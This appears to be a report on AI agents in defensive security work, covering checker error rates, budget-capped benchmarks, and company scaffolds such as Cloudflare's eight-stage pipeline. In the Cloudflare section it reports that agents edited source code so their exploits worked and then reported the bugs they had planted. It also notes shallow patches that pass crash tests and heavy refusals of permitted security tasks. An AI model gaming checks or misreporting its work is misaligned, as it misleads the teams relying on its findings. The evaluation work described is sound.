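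Adding more models does not guarantee a better check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which agents reviewed one another's reports. In one case, more than 80 agents endorsed a report of a cryptographic vulnerability, but a single test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. In another, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw, and a person had to overrule them to keep it. The paper suggests that models may agree because they learned the same mistaken assumptions from their training data.

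A checker can also judge a report correctly and still miss something useful. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which tested agents on filtering false alarms, notes that an agent may correctly reject the stated reason for an alert but point to a different flaw in the same code. A filter that returns only "true" or "false" would discard that finding.

### How checking errors build up

When a checker makes mistakes, more attempts give it more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it has a 5% chance of accepting each wrong answer, and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

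Iyengar derives a formula for a team that uses an answer the checker has accepted. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted is a = τp. The chance that the checker accepts an attempt at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). After N attempts, the team ends up with a correct answer with probability:

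S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 100% as N grows. The success rate therefore can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a perfect checker, f is zero and the limit is 100%.

Suppose an agent writes patches and a team uses the first one that passes its tests. The tests accept 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The formula gives these results for an easier and a harder bug:

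| | Easier bug (20% per attempt) | Harder bug (2% per attempt) |
| - | - | - |
| Correct patch after one attempt | 18% | 1.8% |
| Wrong patch after one attempt | 8% | 9.8% |
| Correct patch after ten attempts | 66% | 11% |
| Wrong patch after ten attempts | 29% | 60% |
| Highest possible success rate | 69% | 16% |

On the harder bug, ten attempts usually produce a patch that passes the tests, but about 84% of such patches are wrong. If the team then considers the flaw fixed, it may be worse off than if the agent had produced no passing patch.

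The best number of attempts can therefore be small even when extra attempts are free. Suppose half the bugs are of each kind, and a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good. The expected benefit is then greatest after two attempts. A third would add slightly more wrong patches than correct ones, because the team would already have patched many of the easier bugs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming tasks. They let models try repeatedly until their code passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a much larger set. When the harm from wrong code was set at four times the benefit of correct code, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was set higher, the best number could be zero. Stroebl and colleagues note that the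 harm may be especially great in security, where a bug can let an attacker in. Their models are now old, but the limit applies to any model whose checker accepts wrong answers.

A security team can use the number of failures before a success as a warning that the accepted answer may be wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), people rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The more attempts the model had needed, the larger the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

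Upgrading the agent's model can also make the checker miss a larger share of wrong programs. In Iyengar's analysis of 17 models, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, a larger share of those from weaker models were wrong. Both findings can hold because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it does make are more plausible. A team that changes models should therefore measure its checker's error rate again.

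Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one judgment per answer with a majority vote of nine judgments, drawn from a pool of eight language models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine judgments raised the success rate by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, they changed it by 0.3 points at most. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a larger vote mostly repeated the error.

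If a team runs its agent only once, a checker can lower the measured score. On SWE-bench Verified, accepting a patch only when a language model rated it at least 50% likely to be correct reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. But this score counts rejected patches and wrong patches equally as failures. A team that would otherwise install the wrong patches might accept a success rate 7.4 points lower to avoid some of those errors.

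## Defensive benchmark tasks under cost limits

Much of a security team's work has no equivalent in a CTF, such as finding unreported flaws, repairing them without breaking the software, and working out from logs what an intruder did. Spending caps affect these jobs very differently. A $10 cap reduced Claude Opus 4.6's successes by about 40% when it had to find and repair a flaw, but by only 2% when it was given the flaw and only had to repair it. In log investigations, a much lower cap lowered four models' scores by 0 to 7 percentage points, although weaknesses in the benchmark mean the true loss could be larger.

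### How defensive tasks differ from CTFs

Someone solving a CTF knows the target has a flaw and can stop after finding the flag, but someone reviewing new code doesn't know how many flaws it has, if any. The reviewer also has to explain each flaw well enough for a developer to fix it. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a flaw into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agents could read the whole codebase but received no description of the flaw, and a report earned credit only if it explained the flaw's cause.

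The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but explained it wrongly. A test that checked only the location would have counted those reports as successes. The judge, Opus 5.5, was also one of the eight models tested.

A patch has to stop the attack and leave the rest of the program working. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The compiler should bundle a function's arguments into an array once there are 15. In one case it used the wrong threshold, and the program later crashed trying to read an array that didn't exist. The developers corrected the threshold, but the agent only added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still crash elsewhere. If the first argument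 was an array, the program continued with the wrong data and gave no error.

An investigation often starts from logs of low-level activity. According to *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), these record which files each process read, wrote or executed and which network connections it made. The analyst must pick out the few entries that belong to the attack. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) contrasts the single goal of a CTF with the several questions an investigation must answer, such as who was involved, where the incident happened and how it unfolded. Analysts usually have to follow several lines of inquiry, each supplying part of the answer.

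### The same cap on hacking and investigation

In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues compared hacking and investigation under the same spending caps. They used one simple scaffold for both and changed only the tools. The hacking tasks were the 39 Cybench challenges. The investigation tasks came from Boss of the SOC (BOTS) v1, a public competition run by Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks.)

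BOTS v1 covers a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. Kassianik and colleagues used 31 of its questions, worth 10,300 points in total. The agent could search the logs and run code for free, and could make a few outside lookups, some of which cost money. For 23 questions, it also received the answers to the earlier questions they depended on. Each model attempted every question and every Cybench challenge three times.

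Most runs had a cap of $2.10 per attempt. To estimate the effect of a lower cap, Kassianik and colleagues rescored the completed attempts, counting any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. The decreases below are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Cybench, full run | Cybench, $0.80 cap | Fall | Investigation, full run | Investigation, $0.80 cap | Fall |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
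| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 55.6% | 18.8 | 93.9% | 91.3% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.3% | 76.1% | 10.3 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 91.5% | 2.6 | 81.0% | 74.1% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 4.0 |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost much more on hacking than on investigation, but GPT-5.5 did the opposite. DeepSeek V4 Pro can't be compared this way because its Cybench run already had a $0.75 cap.

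For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the difference may reflect how much each model spent. Opus 4.8 averaged $0.81 per Cybench attempt, in a July run that scored 76.2%, and $0.31 per investigation question. GPT-5.5 averaged $0.36 on Cybench and $0.61 on the investigations. Each model's score fell more on the benchmark where it spent more, so an $0.80 cap was not equally strict for the two models.

DeepSeek V4 Flash doesn't fit this explanation. It cost about the same to run on each kind of task, $0.42 and $0.47, but lost points only on Cybench. Its expensive hacking attempts sometimes succeeded, while no investigation attempt that cost more than $0.80 earned any points.

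The investigation cap also covered paid lookups. The registration history of an internet domain cost $1.29, so buying one put an attempt over the cap even if the model had done very little reasoning. These purchases may account for some of the losses on investigations. A team could prevent them by removing the domain-history tool, which would be cheaper than raising the budget.

Kassianik and colleagues also reran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the investigations with the cap raised from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt. Its score rose by 0.9 points, from 73.0% to 73.9%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

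This is weak evidence that more spending doesn't help, because the second run cost less in total ($39.29) than the first ($43.50). A limit of 250 messages per attempt also stopped 14 of the 93 attempts in the second run and 8 in the first, and some of those may have had money left.

### How much the investigation scores show

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in an investigation depends more on choosing the right searches and lookups than on having a larger budget. The strongest models got nearly all their points within about 20 tool calls per question. Opus 4.8 scored highest with 603 calls in total, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 21 points lower.

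Opus 4.8 may have needed few searches because it already knew many of the answers. BOTS v1 is an old public dataset, and Kassianik and colleagues checked how much each model could answer with no tools at all:

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | Full agent |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
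| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 scored half the points from the questions alone, so Fable 5 is better evidence that good investigation on this dataset can be cheap. Fable 5 could answer little without the logs, but with them it reached 88.4% using 309 tool calls, about three per question, and averaged $0.34 per attempt.

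A spending cap can have little effect on answers the model already knows. The full agent also had the earlier answers, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column. On that basis, the tools added about 19 points for Opus 4.8, and the $0.80 cap removed 2.6 of them, or 14%. For GPT-5.5, the cap removed 6.9 of 19 points, or 37%. These figures are rough because they assume the model would know the same answers in both runs, and each no-tools test ran only once. Even so, GPT-5.5's loss looks far more serious when measured this way than as a drop from 81.0% to 74.1%.

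A separate problem is that the hints given after wrong answers deducted few points, so an agent that first got a question wrong could still earn most of its points. Out of 10,300 points, Opus 4.8 lost only 133 to hints and 500 to questions it never answered correctly. Without hints, it might have lost all the points for every question it first got wrong. A team investigating a real intrusion would get no hints, and would not start most of its questions with the earlier answers already confirmed.

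A larger budget also can't raise a score near 100% by much. Opus 4.8 could gain at most 6.1 points on the investigations, compared with 25.6 on Cybench.

Applying the cap after the fact is less of a weakness here because the agents didn't know their spending limits. A real cap of $0.80 would have stopped them at much the same points.

Changes in access affected scores far more than any budget reduction in the study did. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts and scored 9.4%. After the researchers' account passed the first level of OpenAI's Trusted Verification around 20 July, the same model scored 87.2% with the same cap, an increase of 78 points.

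The three GPT-5.6 models also scored 12.5 to 14.2 points lower on the investigations after verification. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the drop to verification, because the date and the provider's systems may also have mattered. The difference between two runs of the same model under the same cap was larger than any budget effect they measured on the investigations. A team that tested two budgets a few weeks apart could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the budget.

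### Finding a flaw costs more than repairing one

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and patching on the same flaws from open-source C and C++ programs. In the patch-only version, the agent received a crash log and the input that caused the crash. In the end-to-end version, the agent received only the code and the tools to build it, and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it, and repair it without failing the project's own tests.

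Claude Code with Opus 4.6 repaired 84.1% of 920 flaws in the patch-only version with a cap of $10 per task, and 85.8% without the cap. In the end-to-end version, it succeeded on 37.9% of tasks with the cap and 62.6% without it. An agent given the crash has a starting point and can test its repair immediately, while an agent without it may spend most of its budget reading code that has no flaws.

Shi and colleagues also measured end-to-end success at lower caps, using older models and an initial set of 615 flaws. All runs had a 90-minute limit.

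| Model and agent | $1 cap | $2 cap | $5 cap | $10 cap | No cap |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% | Not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% | Not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% | Not run |

The budget changes which model looks best. At $1 or $2, Opus 4.5 came last because its tokens cost the most. Without a cap, it scored higher than any of the other three did at $10. Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped improving by $5, so a team using it would have gained little by paying more.

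These scores include any real flaw the agent found and repaired. Opus 4.6 repaired the known flaw in only 15.7% of the end-to-end tasks with the cap and 26.2% without it.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Most models detected between 31% and 38% of the flaws, although their average spending ranged from $0.05 to $1.77 per case. *CyberChainBench* takes this as a sign that reasoning ability limits detection more than compute does. But it compares different models, each at its own level of spending. A model that spends $1.77 per case might still do much worse if capped at $0.50.

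Patching scores are much lower on a stricter test, PatchBench, but budget still matters little. Agents received a crashing input for each of 213 flaws. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper repair lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, and altered the surrounding code so that agents could not copy a remembered fix. They then tested each patch with other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and checked that the program still gave the right output on harmless inputs.

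Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks with a $5 cap and 61.5% with a $15 cap, but did not improve further with caps up to $25. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2% as the cap increased from $5 to $25. The $25 cap stopped each agent on at most 1.4% of tasks. All 11 agents in the study failed to solve the same 67 flaws.

A team that tested only for the original crash would have concluded that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 97.2% of the flaws, 38 points more than it actually solved. About half of its patches that passed this test but failed the full validation had added a narrow check near the crash, as in the mruby example. The full validation needs a correctly repaired version for comparison, which a team with a new flaw doesn't have. More careful testing and review might solve this problem, but a larger budget for the agent would not.

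By November 2026, some cheap models were doing well on similar work. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) has 60 tasks in which models must find a crash without a description and 56 in which they must patch one, all run in mini-swe-agent, a simple scaffold. The top model scored 80.4% at $3.66 per task. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3% at $0.13 per task, so even an $0.80 cap would probably stop few of its runs.

Refusals can still outweigh this progress because Vals AI counts them as failures. The ordinary version of Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, while an entry marked "CVP", apparently run with special access for security work, scored 74.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%, although both Astra models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network with their safeguards off.

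### Custom and off-the-shelf agents on the same model

If most of the difficulty in patching is ordinary software work, a general coding product should do well at it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, found this with early 2025 models. They built 25 real systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

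- In Detect, the agent had to find a flaw in the system and write a working exploit without being told what to look for.
- In Exploit, it received the original report and had to write an exploit for that flaw.
- In Patch, it received details of the flaw and had to repair it without breaking the system.

The custom agent ran shell commands in a simple loop. Two models ran in both the custom agent and an off-the-shelf product. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

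| Model | Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| o3, high effort | Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3, high effort | Custom | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The off-the-shelf agents outscored the custom agent on patching by 55 points with o3 and 27.5 points with Claude. Codex also patched for less than a sixth of the custom agent's token cost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the products' tools for reading and editing files helped with repairs but were less useful for writing exploits. The custom agent was also limited to 50 model calls, with at most 8,192 input and 8,192 output tokens, which is very little for work on a large codebase.

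The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest exploit score, 67.5%, but it used the model's "thinking" version and led Claude Code by only four tasks. With o3, Codex led the custom agent by four tasks. The evidence that a custom agent is better at exploitation is weak, but the patching leads of 11 and 22 tasks are too large to be due to chance. Safety refusals may have lowered Codex's scores, because they affected 14.1% of its runs with o3 and 0.37% of the custom agent's.

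Nobody appears to have rerun BountyBench with 2026 models, but PatchBench offers a more recent comparison. It included the three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest to build software that finds and repairs flaws automatically. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two of these specialised systems solved 42.7% and 29.6% of the tasks, compared with 59.2% for Codex and 58.2% for OpenHands. The third, Atlantis, solved only 48.4%, even though it used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 and had $20 per task instead of $5.

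Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's result to fixed procedures designed for weaker models. One of its components could change only one function per patch. The elicitation gap is negative here, meaning a team would have done better with the product it could install in minutes than with a system that had placed near the top of a contest in this kind of work.

Different general scaffolds can also produce very similar scores. *SecProbe* (2026) tested security repair in two simple scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and Terminus-2. GLM-5.3 fully repaired the code in 26.9% of runs with mini-swe-agent and 28.3% with Terminus-2, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25.2% and 26.1%, respectively.

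Using a product's security mode instead of its general one can raise or lower the detection rate. In the tests on real code changes, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 points lower than ordinary Codex with the same model, mostly because it sometimes reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code scaffold had a rate 7.7 points higher than the general agent on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to review.

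A security mode may also leave out some kinds of flaw on purpose. Claude Code's `/security-review` command excludes one class of flaw and reports two others only when confidence is extremely high. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the command with Opus 5 on web applications. The command found 9 of 20 flaws in those classes, while the same model with a general audit prompt found 16. Such rules may spare analysts many false reports, but a team that doesn't know about them could assume that code is safe because no flaws were reported.

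A conventional scanner came first in the study, finding 89 of 108 flaws. All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells that scanner. Opus 5 found 85 flaws in Claude Code's security mode. Within Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but found fewer flaws, 34 compared with 45.

That difference partly reflects a strict scoring rule. An agent had to locate the relevant lines to within two lines, and Sol often pointed slightly above the dangerous line. With a tolerance of ten lines, its total rose by 37, to 71. A developer reading Sol's report would probably have spotted the flaw, so the result doesn't show that paying for the stronger model was a waste.

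Two other vendors have found large differences between off-the-shelf agents. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, asked agents to write missing code in real projects without telling them that the code mattered for security. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports one run on each of 200 tasks. Fable 5 wrote code that worked and passed hidden security tests on 29% of tasks in the coding product Cursor and 19% in Claude Code. Both figures exclude answers that the model seemed to have memorised, because leaked and remembered fixes had inflated some of the company's earlier scores, according to *Recall not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026).

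In 13 cases, both agents wrote working code but only Cursor's was secure, and in three cases only Claude Code's was. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Small features of a scaffold can affect the result. In one case, Claude Code first wrote a secure version of a file-handling function, but its editing tool rejected the change because the agent had not yet read the file. When the agent wrote the code again, it left out one of the security checks. The model also differed slightly between the two products, because Cursor was switching between versions of Fable 5 with and without extended reasoning during the test.

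Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard run by a cloud-security company, shows even larger gaps. Wiz describes its tasks as offensive, but one category of 176 asks agents to find flaws in source code, which defenders do too. These are the scores in that category, counting the best of three runs on each task:

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | OpenCode |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.4% | 12.3% | Not run | 15.1% |
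| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 42.9% | Not run | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 36.6% | 23.9% |

Each of these models did best in its own maker's product, but three other Gemini models found more flaws when run in Claude Code than in Gemini CLI. A team that chose Opus 4.6 for its score in Claude Code and then ran it in OpenCode would have lost 34 points, far more than any model lost under the $0.80 cap in Kassianik and colleagues' tests.

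## What security teams have found in their own code and systems

Security teams that search their own software have to confirm each flaw without a known answer to check it against, and then get it fixed. Several teams have used AI agents to find serious flaws in real software, in one case for under £150 in tokens. Covering a large codebase took a custom scaffold and cost far more. Most published accounts come from companies that sell AI models or security products, and only one compares scaffolds on the same model.

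### Cloudflare's scaffold

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. It received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model so they can secure their software. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, describes running the model on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories.

Cloudflare's engineers first tried using AI to find vulnerabilities in 2025, when they pointed a generic coding agent at a repository. The agent reported some, but it covered too little of the code. Coding agents follow one hypothesis at a time, which suits a single task such as building a feature. A thorough search has to check for one kind of flaw in one component, then repeat this thousands of times for other flaws and components. The agent's context window also fills up early. Cloudflare estimates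 that in a repository of 100,000 lines, one session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target before the agent has to compact its context and starts losing findings, but it gives no measurement to support that figure. It still considers a plain coding agent suitable for a researcher who already has a lead.

Cloudflare's engineers therefore built a scaffold with eight stages, partly with Mythos Preview's help:

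| Stage | What happens |
| - | - |
| Recon | Agents read the repository, describe how it works and where outside input enters, and draw up the first tasks |
| Hunt | About fifty agents work at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one area, and run code to test their suspicions |
| Validate | A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and cannot report any of its own |
| Gapfill | Areas that the hunters only skimmed go back into the queue |
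| Dedupe | Findings with the same root cause become one record |
| Trace | For a flaw in a shared library, agents check each program that uses it to see whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | Each reachable flaw leads to new hunting tasks in the programs it affects |
| Report | An agent writes up the finding in a fixed format |

Suppose a shared library mishandles oversized images. A hunter assigned to its memory errors writes a small program that crashes the library. The validator rereads the code, looking for a size check the hunter missed. If there is none, tracers look for products that pass the library images from untrusted sources. If only an internal tool uses the library, the flaw is real but less urgent.

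According to Cloudflare, a model told to find vulnerabilities in a repository tends to search without focus, but does much better when asked about one kind of attack on one function. The company also found that a second agent, with a different prompt and model, catches false reports that the first misses when it checks its own work.

Cloudflare did not publish a test of the plain agent and the scaffold on the same code with the same model and budget, and its engineering report does not give the number of flaws or the cost. Its early attempts used older models, so some of the improvement may come from Mythos Preview. Other models in the same scaffold found a fair number of the same bugs but often stopped before combining them into a working attack, which suggests that both the scaffold and the model mattered.

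### From one prompt to 128 repositories

*Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas) explains how Cloudflare developed the system. It began as a skill, a file of about 450 lines of instructions that a coding agent followed to run a whole audit in one session. A single run found about half the bugs that repeated runs would find, mostly the simpler ones. This is compatible with the 0.1% estimate, because repeated runs may also miss most of the bugs in the code.

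The skill had three problems. The agent's context window filled up after about an hour, a crash lost all the work, and a session in one repository couldn't trace how other programs used the code. The engineers gave each phase its own agent and stored the results in a database. Within about six weeks, the system could cover 128 repositories. Jones and colleagues recommend that a new team start with only the recon, hunt and validate stages and add others when their absence causes a specific problem. Cloudflare has published the skill, so a small team can try it without building anything.

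Agents sometimes edited the source code so that their exploits would work, then reported the bugs they had created. Cloudflare now requires a draft patch and a test that demonstrates each flaw in the original code. A different model then assesses whether the flaw matters in the company's live systems.

The scaffold had produced 20,799 candidate findings by the time of the guide, and about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another scaffold brought the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Jones and colleagues don't report how many of these the engineers confirmed, and they decline to estimate how many flaws the system misses because nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

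Cloudflare doesn't give a total cost either, but it reports that almost all the computing budget goes to the hunt stage and that each extra pass costs about half as much as the first. The longest scan took just over 14 hours. Cloudflare runs these scans periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper scaffolds for checking each code change.

### Default agents on real web applications

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports a test of how much default agents can find, run by Semgrep, which sells code scanners. Staff ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. They used a simple prompt for each of six kinds of flaw, ran each prompt once, and checked all 445 reports by hand.

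Claude Code found 46 real flaws, 14% of its reports, and Codex found 21, or 18%. Claude Code's runs cost $114, about $2.50 per real flaw, but it produced 284 false reports. At half an hour each, as in the earlier triage example, dismissing them would take 142 hours of work, which would cost far more than the tokens. Results also varied between runs, with three identical runs on one application producing 3, 6 and 11 findings.

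Both models are now old. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), from June, is the closest successor. Semgrep's researchers had already identified flaws in a set of open-source repositories, so they could measure both how many reports were real and how many of the known flaws each system found:

| System | Reports that were real | Known flaws found | Cost per real finding |
| - | - | - | - |
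| Opus 4.8 with a tuned prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a tuned prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

In 2025, Claude Code produced about six false reports for every real one, while Opus 4.8 with a prompt produced 0.4 false reports for every real one. The two tests used different code and prompts, so the change in model may not be the only reason for the improvement. The main weakness in the newer test was coverage, which Cloudflare had already complained about.

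Semgrep Multimodal uses conventional program analysis to list the places where an application accepts input, then gives them to the model one at a time. With the same model, it found 31 percentage points more of the known flaws than the tuned prompt. This is the best evidence here for a scaffold that divides a codebase into narrow tasks, though Semgrep sells the product and compiled the list of known flaws used for scoring. Claude Security, Anthropic's scaffold, found no more than the tuned prompt and cost nearly 100 times as much per real finding.

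Semgrep also improved its prompt, which roughly doubled the share of flaws that the models found on their own. Its product had found seven to eight times as many flaws as the model alone in earlier tests, but found only 3.5 times as many after the change. A team could copy that improvement for free, but even the best system in the table missed more than half of the known flaws.

Giving an agent a scanner may not help. Cloudflare gave its hunting agents access to Semgrep's conventional scanner, and they did not use it once in a month. Semgrep Multimodal instead runs its analysis first, and that analysis determines which places the model examines.

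### What a month of searching cost Tenable

Tenable, another security company in Project Glasswing, also tried a plain coding agent first. Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that on a complex service the agent used most of its context window working out how the code was organised, leaving little room to look for flaws. Tenable then built a scaffold that closely resembles Cloudflare's, including the fifty narrow hunters, so the two accounts may not be independent.

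Tenable reports that one engineer made 71 runs on 37 repositories in June 2026, which cost about $41,718 at list price. The median run cost about $47, but the average was $588 and the most expensive exceeded $9,000. A per-run cap of $100 would therefore have left at least half the runs unaffected but stopped the deep sweeps of large services. Tenable doesn't report which runs found the most important flaws, so it is unknown how many of those flaws the cap would have caused it to miss.

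The company advises three passes over any service where coverage matters. In its tests, each pass found half as many new flaws as the one before. If this pattern continues, one pass would find 50% of the flaws the scaffold would eventually find, two would find 75%, and three would find 87.5%. The scaffold may never find some flaws. At the average cost per run, three passes over all 37 repositories would cost about $65,000.

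Identical runs can also produce different findings. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports differences of up to 30% in the number of findings and in their severity ratings. Semgrep warns that many tracking systems treat a flaw as fixed if it no longer appears in a scan. When an AI agent does the scanning, a flaw missing from the results may still be in the code.

Tenable says the real limit is senior staff. Its wider trial took 11 experts more than 500 hours and used over 40 billion tokens. At the June price per token, those tokens would cost about $165,000, compared with $40,000 for 500 hours of staff time at $80 an hour. Tenable's claim therefore makes more sense as one about scarcity than about cost, because only someone who knows the system well can specify which attacks to look for and judge the results.

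### A cheaper search of AISI's own cloud

AISI's experience in July 2026 was quite different. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a staging copy of its research platform. The copy ran separately from the live system and held no real data. AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

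- A commercial coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An autonomous agent, built with AISI's own testing software, tried to reach data that a researcher should not see.
- A security researcher directed a commercial coding agent, approving each action and following up promising leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found a misconfiguration that let one user reach other users' data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

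The source review was the easiest to start but took the most staff time overall. It produced the most reports rated high or critical, and experienced engineers found that many of the reported issues were less serious than the model's ratings indicated or impossible to exploit. Some reports described deliberate design choices.

A commercial agent with a skilled user was therefore enough for a serious finding, though few ordinary teams have AISI's experience with these models. This fits Cloudflare's advice, because AISI gave the agent a starting point and a goal instead of asking it to cover everything. The agent also got feedback from the live environment, since an attempt to read forbidden data either succeeds or fails. AISI doesn't report staff hours, but one engineer working the full two weeks at $80 an hour would cost $6,400, several times the token bill.

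### What ordinary teams report

Surveys suggest that many teams are less impressed. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that over three-quarters of the security staff surveyed said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. The tools may still have been useful, since a tool that misses one critical flaw can find others that staff would have missed.

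Security teams also have trouble checking findings. Nearly half of large enterprises close or shelve findings they haven't confirmed while their backlogs grow, according to a survey of 214 experts covered in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026). At such a firm, an agent that finds more flaws could report a serious one that nobody checks.

Overall security funding is flat, though AI dominates new spending, according to an IANS survey covered in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026). A team with a flat budget would struggle to match the $41,718 that one Tenable engineer used in a month.

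### From reports to fixes

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, and pays six outside security firms to check some of the findings. It publishes running totals on a dashboard, and a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
| - | - |
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
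| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that reached the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check, so some may be false.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but were not marked fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the 217 are part of Anthropic's 629 and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

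The ledger seems to lag behind the dashboard. VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes between early September and November, while the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

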